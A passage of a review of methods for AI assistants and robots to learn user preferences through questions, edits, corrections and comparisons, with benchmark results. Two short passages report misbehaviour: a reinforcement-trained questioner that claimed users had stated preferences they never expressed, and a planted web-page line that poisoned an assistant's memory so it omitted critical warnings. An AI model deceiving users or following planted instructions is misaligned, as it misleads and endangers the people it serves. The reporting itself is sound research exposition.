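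PEBOL starts by assuming that a new user is equally likely to enjoy any item, and OPEN relies on GPT-4's estimate of which features matter. Neither system uses the preferences of other users who gave similar answers.

### Learning which preferences go together

In the earlier example, the program could predict the user's preference about worked examples only because it knew how common that preference is in each type of user. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, learned such links from data. Their method, CAPE, is for a "cold start", when an assistant has no history with a user. They point out that the same problem arises with familiar users when a new task depends on preferences that earlier conversations did not cover.

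CAPE does most of its learning before a new user arrives, using complete preference profiles from many people to estimate how each attribute relates to the others. It might learn, for example, that people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. The new user then answers five questions. CAPE updates its predictions after each answer and fills in the whole profile, including attributes the questions didn't cover. GPT-4.1 then writes a response to suit that profile.

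Bose and colleagues tried two ways of representing the links. One is a mixture of user types, which works just like the worked example. The other, Bayesian linear regression, predicts each attribute from the remaining 14. For each of those 14, the model takes two inputs: whether the user has given a rating, and what the rating was. With a constant, that makes 29 parameters per attribute, or about 12,000 for roughly 400 attributes. The regression was consistently better and produced all the main results. It stores no probabilities for types of user, and a new answer changes the inputs but not the learned weights. In this version, the information gain from asking about attribute $c$ is the expected fall in the variance of the other predictions:

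$$I(c) = \sum_{c' \neq c} \Big[\mathrm{Var}[v_{c'} \mid \mathcal{H}_t] - \mathbb{E}_{v}\,\mathrm{Var}[v_{c'} \mid \mathcal{H}_t, (c, v)]\Big].$$

The sum leaves out $c$ itself, so a preference that predicts nothing else scores zero, as the bullet points did, even if the user cares strongly about it.

CAPE adapts its questions to the user's earlier answers. In one example, two simulated users both want to know why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE asks each how much they want a conversational tone, on a scale from 1 to 5. One answers 5, so CAPE goes on to ask about humour and real-world examples. The other answers 1, so it asks about formal definitions and structure. In both conversations, it finds all three attributes the user cares about.

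The full test used profiles from the PrefDisco benchmark in medicine, mathematics, social reasoning and common sense, with 100 problems per domain and 50 users per problem. The test problems did not appear in training. Bose and colleagues removed attributes that appeared in at least a tenth of the tasks, which made it harder to succeed by asking the same few questions every time. A user typically cared about only two to four of the 15 attributes that CAPE could ask about.

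They scored each method relative to two reference points. The generic answer, written with no knowledge of the user, counts as 0%, and the answer written from the user's true profile, the oracle, counts as 100%:

$$\text{share of the oracle's gain} = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{generic}}}{S_{\text{oracle}} - S_{\text{generic}}} \times 100.$$

CAPE averaged 80.8%, compared with 68.5% for the strongest competing questioning method, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions that led to a better final answer. The averages in the last column give each domain equal weight.

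| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to ask | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| CollabLLM | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 | 22.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Average preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

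### How much the questions add

The method in the fourth row of the table asks no questions and gives every user the average profile. It reaches 75.5% and beats reinforcement learning in three of the four domains. CAPE, in the fifth row, leads reinforcement learning by about 12 points but leads the average profile by only about 5. Asking five questions and drawing inferences from the answers therefore closes roughly a fifth of the gap between the average profile and the true one.

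The average profile's high score suggests that, at least among these simulated users, people who care about an attribute mostly want similar things from it. For example, few people who care about clear structure want less of it. The average profile serves those few badly, but a mean over all users hides this.

Prompting and CollabLLM scored lowest because neither method had access to other people's preferences, and GPT-4.1 had instructions to use neutral defaults for anything the conversation hadn't covered. When a person cares about three of 15 attributes, five questions will often miss all three. The comparison didn't include a current frontier model as the questioner, so it doesn't show how CAPE would fare against one.

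The model trained by reinforcement learning had access to the same profiles as CAPE, but in a less useful form. CAPE received each preference separately, whereas the language model received the answers to its five questions and then a single score for the final result, which didn't show which questions had helped. With 20 attributes there are about 1.9 million possible sequences of five questions, and Bose and colleagues argue that the training needed grows exponentially with the number of questions. In practice, the model learned a mostly fixed sequence. Its first three questions to eight users with entirely different preferences were about hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention, in that order. In mathematics, it asked everyone the same questions.

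This is a failure of one training set-up, and Bose and colleagues describe a fairer test that they have not run. That test would give the reinforcement learner CAPE's fixed belief model and reward it after each question. The comparison would then measure only how well each method plans its questions, not whether it can also work out which preferences go together.

The same caution applies to CAPE's efficiency figures. CAPE matched reinforcement learning's score with 2.5 times fewer questions in mathematics and 7 times fewer in medicine. In social reasoning and common sense, it scored higher after one question than reinforcement learning did after 15, which is the basis for the claim of a more than fifteenfold saving. But in those two domains, the average profile scored higher with no questions than reinforcement learning did with five, so much of the saving seems to come from knowing what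 people usually want.

When two users gave different answers to the same question, CAPE asked them different next questions in 39% to 62% of cases, depending on the domain, compared with 0% to 28% for reinforcement learning. Asking different questions does not always help, however. In mathematics, CollabLLM did so more often than CAPE, in 44% of cases, but it moved between generic topics and reached only 26% of the oracle's gain.

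The most surprising result is that CAPE does almost as well when it chooses questions at random. Bose and colleagues replaced its selection rule with a random draw from the remaining attributes and kept everything else the same. On the judge's scale of 1 to 5, random questions scored only 0.01 below the best rule in every domain, which is within the normal variation between repeated trials. They had picked the best rule for each domain on separate validation data, where information gain won only for common sense and some form of uncertainty sampling won in the other three domains. In mathematics, information gain scored slightly below random choice, at 4.34 against 4.36.

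Five adaptively chosen questions did as well as six random ones. Removing the learned links between preferences hurt performance much more than choosing questions at random, because further questions then barely improved on the average profile. So CAPE's gain over that profile comes mainly from what it infers from each answer, and only slightly from how it chooses the questions. None of the rules planned more than one question ahead. Bose and colleagues expect such planning to help more when an assistant can ask fewer questions or has a weaker belief model.

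### Real answers and a wrong belief

An accurate belief about which preferences go together therefore helps more than a clever choice of question. In *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026) tested what happens with real people, who may not fit that belief. They used recorded answers from the World Values Survey, which asks about family, politics, religion and work. After filtering, they had 91 questions and more than 88,000 respondents. The task was to ask each person some of the questions and predict their answers to five others.

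Their belief state covered 2,058 personas, each based on a real American who had answered more than 500 questions in a different study. GPT-5-mini estimated how likely each persona was to give each of the four possible answers to every survey question. The program then updated the personas' probabilities by Bayes' rule, as in the example with types A and B. It used about 70,000 respondents to set the starting probabilities and 17,692 others for the test.

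Wang and colleagues tested a program that chose questions to reduce uncertainty about the five target answers. They compared adapting the questions to each person's answers with asking everyone the same list, chosen in advance. The table gives the log loss, which is higher when the program gives less probability to the person's actual answer. A uniform guess over four answers would score 1.39.

| Questions asked | Adaptive | Fixed list | Random |
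|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.019 | 1.039 | 1.033 |
| 10 | 1.006 | 1.020 | 1.022 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 1.010 |
| 50 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| 86 (all) | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Adaptive questions gave the best predictions after five and ten questions, but by 15 the fixed list gave better ones. The fixed list's predictions were also better after 20 questions than after all 86. Neither happened with invented respondents who answered exactly as the personas would. For them, adaptive questions gave the best predictions until the program had asked every question, and those predictions kept improving with more answers.

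Wang and colleagues suggest that the adaptive method settles on a view of the user too early. In the worked example, the program uses an estimate that 10% of type B users say yes to question 1. If the true figure is 40%, a "yes" should raise the probability of type A to 0.69, but the program raises it to 0.9. It then chooses later questions based on what is probably a wrong estimate of the user. A fixed list avoids this because its questions don't depend on the early answers.

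Overconfident personas did more harm. In one variant, each persona gave its most likely answer 90% of the time, and the fixed list's loss grew from 1.03 after five questions to 1.47 after all 86, which is worse than a uniform guess. Each answer that didn't fit a persona ruled it out, even if that persona might have predicted the person well.

An assistant will rarely get to ask more than ten questions, so it would normally stay in the range where adapting the questions helps. But after five questions, the adaptive method's loss was only 0.014 lower than that of random questions. The data were also real people's survey answers about religion or work, not requests to an assistant.

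### What the calculation leaves out

CAPE can ask only about attributes on its list. If a user's main concern isn't there, no question will reveal it, and the user can't bring it up. In open dialogue, a user asked about hobbies can mention a bad knee. Bose and colleagues leave the automatic discovery of new attributes to future work.

The answers also have a fixed form. CAPE's simulated users either gave a rating from 1 to 5 or said they had no strong preference. Ruth, who drinks coffee but not after two o'clock, would struggle to choose a number. PEBOL shows one way to turn words into numbers, but it accepted only "yes" and "no". Any misreading by its language model would also enter the belief state as if the user had said it.

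The simulated users were also consistent and answered only what the question asked. Austin and colleagues did test unreliable answers by making a quarter or half of the replies random, and PEBOL generally stayed ahead. But real people's mistakes are systematic rather than random. They misunderstand the same question in the same way, or report what they would like to want. Bose and colleagues had a different problem with a friendlier simulated user that elaborated on its answers. A version of the reinforcement learner started to open its questions with "You mentioned", followed by a preference the user had never expressed. The simulated user accepted these claims, so training didn't discourage them.

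Predicting a user's preferences from other people's answers can cause errors that open dialogue largely avoids. In the worked example, 26% of the users who say yes to question 1 don't want worked examples, but an assistant that acts on its prediction gives them some anyway. These errors affect people whose tastes differ from those of others who give the same answers. Bose and colleagues warn that the correlations may also encode social biases. If the profiles link a job or a level of education to a wish for simple language, the assistant may talk down to someone without asking what style they prefer.

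This is harder to judge because PrefDisco's profiles are partly a language model's guesses. The correlations that CAPE learned may reflect that model's assumptions about how a luthier or a doctor thinks, and real users' preferences may not correlate in the same way. Bose and colleagues recommend that assistants disclose when they have inferred a preference that the user didn't state, and let the user correct it.

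## Learning from edits, corrections and changes of mind

An assistant usually asks a question because it has no relevant preference on record. If it has a note that its user likes coffee, it brings coffee without asking, even when the note is wrong or out of date. The user's reaction can then expose the error. Reactions can also reveal preferences that the user could not have described in advance.

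### What a reaction adds to an answer

People can overlook a case until they see it, as the GATE participant did with .edu addresses. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, expect this to happen often, because users may not be aware of all their preferences or may leave them out of a request. Many people also find it easier to fix a draft than to work out a better prompt. They would make these edits anyway, so the feedback takes no extra effort. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, similarly argue that users seldom state how they like an assistant to behave, but reveal it when they correct the assistant or let it take a shortcut.

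People seldom give reasons for their reactions, however. Suppose Ruth cuts the last paragraph of an email that her assistant drafted to her landlord. She may prefer short emails in general, or she may want to sound firmer with her landlord in particular. The paragraph may also have contained a wrong date, in which case the cut reveals nothing about her preferences. A draft that she leaves alone is just as hard to interpret, since she may have liked it or been in a hurry.

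### Turning edits into descriptions

Gao and colleagues' method, CIPHER, uses a language model to guess the preference behind each edit. It stores the guess as a short description, such as "bullet points, brief", with a numerical representation of the text the user was working on. For each new text, CIPHER retrieves the descriptions stored with the most similar past texts (one or five in the experiments). The language model combines these descriptions and writes a draft to match.

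If the user edits the draft heavily, CIPHER has the model compare the two versions and infer a new description of the user's preferences. If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the description it has just used. With little or no edit to learn from, the model would wrongly conclude that the user has no preference.

The aim is to minimise the total editing over $T$ rounds,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_{\text{edit}}(y_t, y'_t),$$

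where $y_t$ is the draft and $y'_t$ is the user's version. The edit distance $\Delta_{\text{edit}}$ is the smallest number of tokens (words or parts of words) that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. If each word is a token, changing "Many thanks for your help" to "Thanks for your help" takes two steps: deleting "Many" and replacing "thanks" with "Thanks". This is only a rough measure of effort. A person can delete a hundred-word paragraph in a second but may need minutes to find one wrong word.

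The experiments ran 200 rounds each of summarising documents and writing emails from notes. The user had a different hidden preference for each source of material. For example, the user wanted news articles retold for young children and Wikipedia pages as bullet points. CIPHER didn't know the source, so it had to work out from the text which of its past descriptions of the user's preferences applied. GPT-4 played both the assistant and the user.

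Without learning, the total edit distance was about 48,000 tokens for summaries and 31,000 for emails. The best versions of CIPHER cut these totals to about 33,000 (just under a third less) and 8,400 (73% less). The user still edited roughly five times as much as when the assistant had the true preference.

Methods that learned one description for all documents helped a little with emails. On summaries they did worse than no learning, with totals of about 58,000 and 65,000. A neutral summary of a Wikipedia page needs some editing, but far less than one written as a children's story. A preference learned from edits can therefore do harm if the system doesn't also learn where it applies.

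CIPHER sometimes mixed up the user's preferences for different sources. The user wanted summaries of research papers in the style of a tweet, with emojis. Near the end of one run, CIPHER's description of this preference also included bullet points, which the user wanted for Wikipedia pages. The rule for unedited drafts may preserve such errors, because if the user doesn't bother to remove the bullet points, CIPHER stores them again as part of the preference.

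Gao and colleagues also asked three people to edit a small sample of summaries. The total edit distance was 211 for CIPHER's summaries and 98 for those written from the true preference. But the researchers had given these people the preference to enforce, so the check doesn't show how well CIPHER would interpret edits that express people's own tastes.

CIPHER leaves the language model unchanged, because training a separate model for every user would be expensive and could undo the results of safety testing. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) instead analyses theoretically how to train a model on edits.

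### Questions before an action, corrections after it

CIPHER learns only after it has produced something the user dislikes. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) presents PAHF, a method that combines corrections with questions. In the paper's example, an agent has no notes about Kate's favourite drink, so it asks, and she says Coke. The next day, relying on its note, it brings Coke without asking, and Kate explains that she is sleepy and prefers tea when she feels that way. Later it brings tea, but Kate has switched to coffee and corrects it again.

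PAHF stores its notes as short texts. When a request arrives, it retrieves the most similar notes, and a language model picks out what is relevant to the task. If the choice is still unclear, the agent can ask one question, and it stores the answer before acting. After a wrong action, the user says what was wrong. A language model checks that the reply contains personal information, so that "thank you" doesn't become a note, and then condenses it. If the condensed reply closely resembles an existing note, the model merges the two and overwrites the old note. Otherwise it adds a new one.

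Liang and colleagues tested PAHF in two simulated settings, with language models playing the users. In the robot setting, the agent reads a description of a home or office and chooses which object to fetch or where to put it. The 40 users have unusual preferences that depend on circumstances, such as wanting herbal tea when drowsy. In the shopping setting, the agent serves 20 users and chooses one of three products or none. A product is acceptable only if all its features are, and some wrong options have just one unacceptable feature.

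Each test had four phases:

1. The agent starts with no notes and learns from feedback over repeated passes through the same tasks.
2. It faces new requests from the same users, without feedback.
3. The tasks from phase 1 return, but the users' preferences have changed, so old notes now lead to wrong choices. The agent receives feedback again.
4. It faces new requests under the changed preferences, without feedback.

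The table shows the percentage of correct choices in the two test phases, with GPT-4o as the agent.

| Agent | Robot, phase 2 | Robot, phase 4 | Shopping, phase 2 | Shopping, phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the robot setting, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. Its notes already contained an answer to each request, so it rarely asked and kept acting on outdated preferences. The shopping results fit this explanation less well, because the same agent improved from 34.4% to 56.0% after the change, and the other two agents with memory gained 28 and 29 points. Something besides the type of feedback must have made phase 4 easier for agents with notes,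 perhaps the extra practice.

PAHF scored only slightly higher than the agent that learned from corrections alone, and in phase 4 of the robot setting the difference was within the margin of error. Questions helped mainly during learning, by preventing early mistakes that the corrections-only agent had to make before it could be corrected. The choice of model mattered more for the final score. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, PAHF reached 82.3% and 78.8% in the two robot tests.

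### How many mistakes to expect

Liang and colleagues also prove that an agent needs both kinds of feedback. Two users might make identical requests all year and both like tea at first, but one switches to coffee in March and the other in June. An agent that ignores corrections and sees no reason to ask gets the same information from both, so it has to treat them alike and will bring one of them the wrong drink between March and June. If the switch is equally likely to come at any point in $T$ tasks, such an agent will make at least about $T/4$ mistakes on average, or 250 in 1,000 tasks, while an agent that updated its notes after the first mistake would make only one.

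The proof assumes that an agent asks only when a request looks ambiguous. An agent that occasionally rechecked old preferences could discover the change without being corrected, but most of those questions would be unnecessary.

Corrections alone fail for a different reason: they come too late for the current task. An agent whose notes make tea and coffee equally likely will guess wrong half the time, and the correction helps later only if the same choice comes up again. If Ruth orders lunch for different guests each week, her corrections about last week's guests may not help with this week's.

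For an agent that uses both, the expected number of mistakes is

$$O(K + \gamma T m^{-k}).$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks, $K$ is the number of times the user's preferences change, and $\gamma$ is the share of tasks that are ambiguous. On each ambiguous task the agent asks $k$ questions, each with $m$ possible answers. The $O$ means the formula holds up to a constant factor, which is 1 in this proof. The agent makes at most one mistake after each change, so changes cause at most $K$ mistakes. There are $\gamma T$ ambiguous tasks, and each question divides the chance of a wrong choice by at least $m$.

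Suppose a user gives an agent 1,000 tasks, of which 20% are ambiguous, and changes preferences four times. Each question has four possible answers. With no questions, the formula gives $4 + 200 = 204$ mistakes. One question per ambiguous task lowers this to $4 + 200/4 = 54$, two lower it to 16.5, and three to about 7. However, the formula doesn't include the burden of questions on the user. Asking a second question interrupts the user 200 more times to prevent 37.5 mistakes, and asking a third interrupts them another 200 times to prevent about nine.

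The result assumes that the user answers truthfully, the agent asks well-chosen questions, and corrections reveal everything the agent needs to know until the next change. The last assumption is hard to meet. In the robot setting, a user's preferences about drinks, storage and temperature all change together, but a correction about drinks doesn't tell the agent which shelf to use, so it may make a separate mistake in each category before its notes are right again.

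### Exceptions and lasting changes

PAHF's simulated users make changes in preference easy to recognise. In one printed conversation, the user says that herbal tea used to be their favourite but that they now prefer coffee. A real user might just ask for coffee, which could mean a new habit or a bad night's sleep. *SPRInG* (2026), which studies how to keep a personalised model up to date, stresses the need to distinguish real changes in preference from ordinary variation. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes the decision as whether each new observation should revise the stored preferences, leave them unchanged, or be kept separate from them.

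If an assistant updates its record too readily, one exception can erase a settled preference. If it updates too slowly, the user has to keep correcting it. Lim, Li and Stein (2026), in *AdaHome*, designed a smart-home assistant to balance these risks. Each time the user confirms or corrects its plan, AdaHome stores the purpose of the request, such as "movie night", with the date and which devices were on or off. For a new request, it retrieves up to ten similar entries and gives each one the weight

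$$w_i = S_i^3\, e^{-0.1 t_i},$$

where $S_i$ is how similar the old request is to the new one and $t_i$ is the entry's age in days. An entry loses half its weight in about a week. The probability that a device should be on is then

$$P(\text{on}) = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the device was on and 0 if it was off.

Suppose someone watches a film every evening and had the lamp off for three evenings, then on for one. If the requests are equally similar, the probability that the lamp should be on the next evening is 0.29, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it stays off. After a second evening with the lamp on, the probability is 0.46, and after a third it is 0.57, which is enough to change the default. But if the same person watches a film only once a week, each entry has about half the weight of the one after it. A single exception then slightly outweighs all the earlier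 weeks combined, however many there were, and changes the default.

Lim and colleagues compared AdaHome with a system that retrieves past interactions and puts them into the language model's prompt. Both used a small model that can run on a cheap home computer.

| Test | AdaHome | Past interactions in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a stable preference | 87.5% | 52.5% |
| Returns to the old preference after an exception | 80% | 10% |
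| Adopts a lasting change | 100% | 30% |
| Average turns needed to adopt it | 2.6 | 2.0 |

AdaHome took slightly longer to adopt a change but was much more reliable. The test had only 30 simulated sequences of eight requests, divided among stable habits, exceptions and lasting changes, so each percentage is based on few cases. A larger model might also have made better use of past interactions in its prompt. Because AdaHome records only whether a device is on or off, it can't learn that someone likes the lamp dimmed.

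Changes in preference are harder to track over longer histories. In MemPABench, the benchmark from *Why Bother Me Again?*, four simulated users each have 99 sessions with an assistant over four months. Five times, a bad outcome leads the user to change a preference. For example, if the assistant sends a message too early, the user might then want to approve messages before they are sent. Li and colleagues counted how often an assistant chose correctly both before and after such a change. Assistants that kept notes in a file and read all of it succeeded in 25.4% of cases. Three systems that retrieved memories by similarity succeeded in 10.8% to 15.0%, about the same as the 11.2% for assistants with no memory, which is low because an assistant that always behaves the same way can't be right both times. When the researchers supplied the current preference, the success rate was 98.3%.

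Results can also depend on how a system records a change. *TransMem* (2026) stores the change itself, so that an assistant can tell the current preference from the one it replaced, and it did better on two benchmarks than the other memory methods it was compared with. *TEPA* (2026) found that once preferences had reversed, a memory that only adds entries performed far worse than no memory. Letting the latest entry override earlier ones helped, but not enough. A version that tested new entries and revoked old ones did about as well as no memory in this experiment.

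### When a correction misleads

Users sometimes correct an assistant by mistake, or for a reason that applies only once. Under the assumptions of Liang and colleagues' proof, such a correction makes the agent's notes wrong, just as a real change of preference would. The agent then makes a mistake on the next relevant task, and the user's objection puts the notes right, so the damage is small as long as the user notices the mistake.

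Some errors are much harder to notice. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a single line planted in a web page led two models to record that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. One model then left something critical out of 93% of its later answers, and the other out of 84%. The user doesn't know that a warning is missing, so has no reason to correct the record.

A correction can also damage a record by replacing more than it should. In one of PAHF's examples, a note records that Avery likes herbal tea, but iced tea when thirsty. After Avery switches from herbal tea to coffee, the agent's context includes only that the favourite drink is coffee. The agent summarises its notes for each task, so the iced tea exception may still be in storage. But a language model that merges two notes and overwrites the original may lose a condition.

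The opposite error is to give a correction too little weight. In MemPABench, one user asked in a personal conversation for one task at a time, and the assistant saved this as a general rule. When the user later corrected this rule at work, the assistant recorded only a narrow exception for closely related items. In a later work task, three of the four models followed the general rule every time, although the user wanted them to organise the topics together.

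AdaHome limits the effect of any one entry by averaging it with others. But this also weakens clear instructions, since "from now on, leave the lamp on" would count no more than one evening's choice. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) relies on the user's words instead. It turns corrections into rules with a stated scope, but does not keep instructions meant for one task or activate a rule whose meaning is unclear. It removes an existing rule only when the user explicitly withdraws it. This protects the record from a stray correction, but an old rule can remain after the user changes a habit without saying so.

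PAHF has no special way to handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback. Liang and colleagues suggest that future systems detect conflicts and ask the user about them. If Ruth asks for hot coffee with lunch, her assistant could ask whether she wants it just today or from now on. Her answer would settle the question in one turn, whereas AdaHome would need several more lunches just to estimate it.

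## Learning preferences on robots

Corrections come after a mistake, and a household robot's mistakes are usually worse than a chatbot's. Ruth can delete a bad draft in a second, but if a robot scrambles the eggs she wanted boiled, she can't undo it. Mistakes that she can reverse still take time to fix. The cleaning robot in Wu, Antonova and colleagues' *TidyBot* (2023) needed 15 to 20 seconds to put away each object, and it would have to make another trip for each one it misplaced. A chatbot can also write three versions and let her pick one, whereas a robot has to act them out or show her a simulation.

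### Tasks, arrangements and movements

People have preferences about which tasks a robot does and in what order, where it puts things, and how it moves. Ruth might want her robot to carry the laundry but leave the cooking to her. She might also want it to set the table before serving the food, keep the glasses on the lowest shelf, and slow down when it comes near her.

Most methods cover only some of these. PAHF's robot tests, for instance, covered only which object to fetch and where to put it. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan with Personalized Preferences*, built a simulated benchmark with 290 household preferences: 80 about the order of tasks, 135 about how to do part of a task, such as whether to store food in a cabinet or on a table, and 75 about details such as how full to fill a cup. Aliasghari and Nejat (2026), in *PARAssist*, observe that research on personalised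 robots mostly studies how people want a task done, and seldom which tasks they want help with.

Preferences about movement are often the hardest to put into words. Ruth may feel that the robot came too close, or gripped her arm too firmly, without knowing what distance or force she would have liked. Words such as "slow" also mean different speeds to different people, as Shankar, Ding and Gao point out in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026). One alternative is to show people different movements and ask which they prefer.

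### Learning a reward from comparisons

A trajectory $\xi$ is the whole course of a movement, including where the robot is at each moment and what it does there. The robot scores trajectories with a reward function, which is usually a weighted sum of features, like the utility that OPEN gave to news articles:

$$R_\theta(\xi) = \sum_i \theta_i\,\Phi_i(\xi).$$

Here $\Phi_i(\xi)$ is the total of feature $i$ over the trajectory, such as the number of seconds the robot spends close to the user. The weight $\theta_i$ is negative if the user dislikes feature $i$. The designer supplies the features, and the robot learns the weights.

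The user compares two trajectories, $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$, and says which is better. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, the probability that the user chooses $\xi_A$ depends only on the difference between the trajectories' rewards, $R_\theta(\xi_A)$ and $R_\theta(\xi_B)$, and equals $1/(1+e^{R_\theta(\xi_B)-R_\theta(\xi_A)})$.

Suppose a robot can bring Ruth her tea by a direct route, which takes 5 seconds and passes within half a metre of her for 3 of them, or by a detour, which takes 8 seconds and never comes that close. Each second of waiting has a known penalty of 0.5, but the penalty for each second of closeness could be 0.4 or 0.8. If it is 0.4, the direct route scores $-3.7$ and the detour $-4.0$, so Ruth is expected to choose the detour 43% of the time. If it is 0.8, the direct route scores $-4.9$, and she is expected to choose the detour 71% of the time. If she chooses the detour,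 the robot raises the probability of the higher penalty from 0.5 to about 0.63.

A single comparison therefore reveals little, and a robot may need dozens. It can get by with fewer if it picks the pairs with the highest information gain. But a weighted sum can also fail to represent what people want. Shankar and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but hates a fast, silent robot because it startles them. With one weight for speed and one for silence, the robot would give that combination the highest score. A designer could add a feature for the combination, but would have to anticipate the problem.

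### Combining a push with a spoken correction

A person can also correct a movement directly, by pushing the robot's arm or turning the wheel of a self-driving car. If the robot planned $\xi_R$ and the push changed it to $\xi_H$, the difference in features, $\Delta\Phi = \Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)$, is evidence about the person's weights. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, start from an existing model of such corrections:

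$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, \theta) \propto \exp\!\big(\theta^\top \Delta\Phi - \lambda \lVert \xi_H - \xi_R \rVert^2\big).$$

People are more likely to make a correction if it improves the trajectory by their own standards and less likely if it takes a lot of effort, where $\lambda$ controls how much effort matters. The usual update moves each weight in the direction of $\Delta\Phi$.

Unfortunately, one push can change several features at once. A driver who steers around a traffic cone also leaves the centre of the lane, and the car may learn that lanes don't matter. QuickLAP uses what the driver says at the same moment to decide which changes were intentional. A language model reads the sentence, the change in features and a description of the scene, and marks the features that the sentence concerns. A second call to the model estimates how much each weight should shift, $\mu_i$, and how confident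 it is. The weight for feature $i$ then changes by

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i\,\sigma_i^2 + 1}.$$

The term $\Lambda_i$ is large for features that the sentence doesn't concern, which keeps their weights almost fixed. The term $\sigma_i^2$ is small when the language model is confident, so the words have more influence than the push.

In an invented example, a driver steers around a cone, which changes the feature for distance from cones by $+1$ and the feature for staying in lane by $-1$. The driver says "Stay away from the cones!", and the language model outputs a shift of 2 for cones, with high confidence, and 0 for the lane. The cone weight, with $\Lambda = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, rises by 1.8. The lane weight, with $\Lambda = 100$ and $\sigma^2 = 4$, falls by only 0.01. If the driver had just said "Careful!", the model might have output a shift of 0.5 for cones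 with low confidence, such as $\sigma^2 = 4$. The cone weight would then rise by 0.9, close to the 1.0 that steering alone would give.

Abi Nader and colleagues first tested this with simulated people whose true weights they knew. They measured the squared error in the learned weights, after scaling both sets so that only relative importance counted. In a driving scene with a cone and a puddle, the error was 0.08 for QuickLAP, 0.59 for pushes alone, and 0.30 when they used language only to select which features to update. When a robot arm had to carry an object around a block, the error was 0.044 for QuickLAP and 0.102 for pushes alone, a reduction of about 56%. In the abstract, they claim a reduction of more than 70% for driving and manipulation together.

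A version that left the push out of the final calculation did just as well in these simulations. Its language model still received information about how the push had changed the features, and the simulated sentences were about things the system measured, such as cones. When 15 non-experts used a steering wheel and language to correct a simulated car, some gave instructions that matched no feature, such as "move to the right lane", and one told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it. In this study, QuickLAP had significantly lower error than either language or pushes alone, and participants ranked it above both. They found it more understandable and collaborative than pushes alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

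The experimenters had shown participants how the car should drive, so the study measured how well people could teach a given behaviour rather than how well they could express their own preferences. Like CAPE, QuickLAP can learn only about the features on its list, and the driving tests used at most six. Learned behaviour spaces such as TacStyle are one alternative to these lists.

### Turning example placements into rules

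People can describe where they keep things much more easily, but they would have to name a place for every object in the house. TidyBot needs only a few examples. The user might type that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, while dark purple and black shirts go in the closet. A language model summarises these examples as the rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes go in the closet. When the robot later finds navy socks on the floor, the model applies the rule and chooses the closet. The robot can learn how to handle objects in the same way, for example that it may toss socks but should place shirts.

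Wu and colleagues tested the rules on 96 written scenarios from four kinds of room, using a version of GPT-3. Each scenario listed two example objects for every storage place, such as a shelf or drawer, and the model had to decide where the same number of new objects should go.

| Information given to the language model | New objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
| No examples, only common sense | 45.6% |
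| The examples themselves | 78.5% |
| Its own summary of the examples | 91.2% |
| A person's summary of the examples | 97.5% |

The summary helped because it stated what the examples had in common. Older models often just listed the example objects, and with one of them accuracy fell from 84.1% on the examples to 75.7% on new objects. Xu and colleagues later found a similar benefit in their benchmark, where models planned better if they first inferred a preference from demonstrations and then used it to plan.

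The rules also made it easier for the robot to recognise objects. Its image classifier was right 95.5% of the time when it chose between categories from the rules, such as light and dark clothing, but only 70.7% of the time when it chose from the names of all the objects in the scenario. In eight real scenarios, the robot put 85.0% of objects in the correct place. The language model chose the right place for every object that the robot located, so nearly all the errors came from failing to find, recognise or handle an object.

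These results are from 2023, and current language models would probably summarise better. They are still good evidence that a preference stored as plain text can carry over to new objects. However, the test used the same room and storage places as the examples, so it didn't show whether a rule for Ruth's wardrobe would help the robot pack her suitcase.

### Training a robot to ask

TidyBot's user has to supply examples before the robot starts. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot that has to ask for what it needs while it works. The benchmark has eight breakfast tasks, such as making an omelette or toast and coffee, and 16 simulated users. Each user has about 14 hidden preferences, of which five or six apply to a typical task. These preferences include using non-dairy milk, pouring cereal before milk, drinking tea iced, and eating in a particular place.

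The robot exists only in a text simulation. It starts with a list of rooms and furniture and has to search for the food and utensils, which change from one trial to the next. At each step it can act, ask the user a question or finish.

Patel and colleagues wrote a small program to check each preference. It tracks the objects through the task and classifies the preference as satisfied, violated or not applicable. If a user wants coffee from the espresso machine when there is one and pour-over coffee otherwise, the program first checks whether the kitchen has an espresso machine. The score is the number of preferences satisfied divided by the number that applied. If the robot never makes the coffee, every preference about coffee counts as violated.

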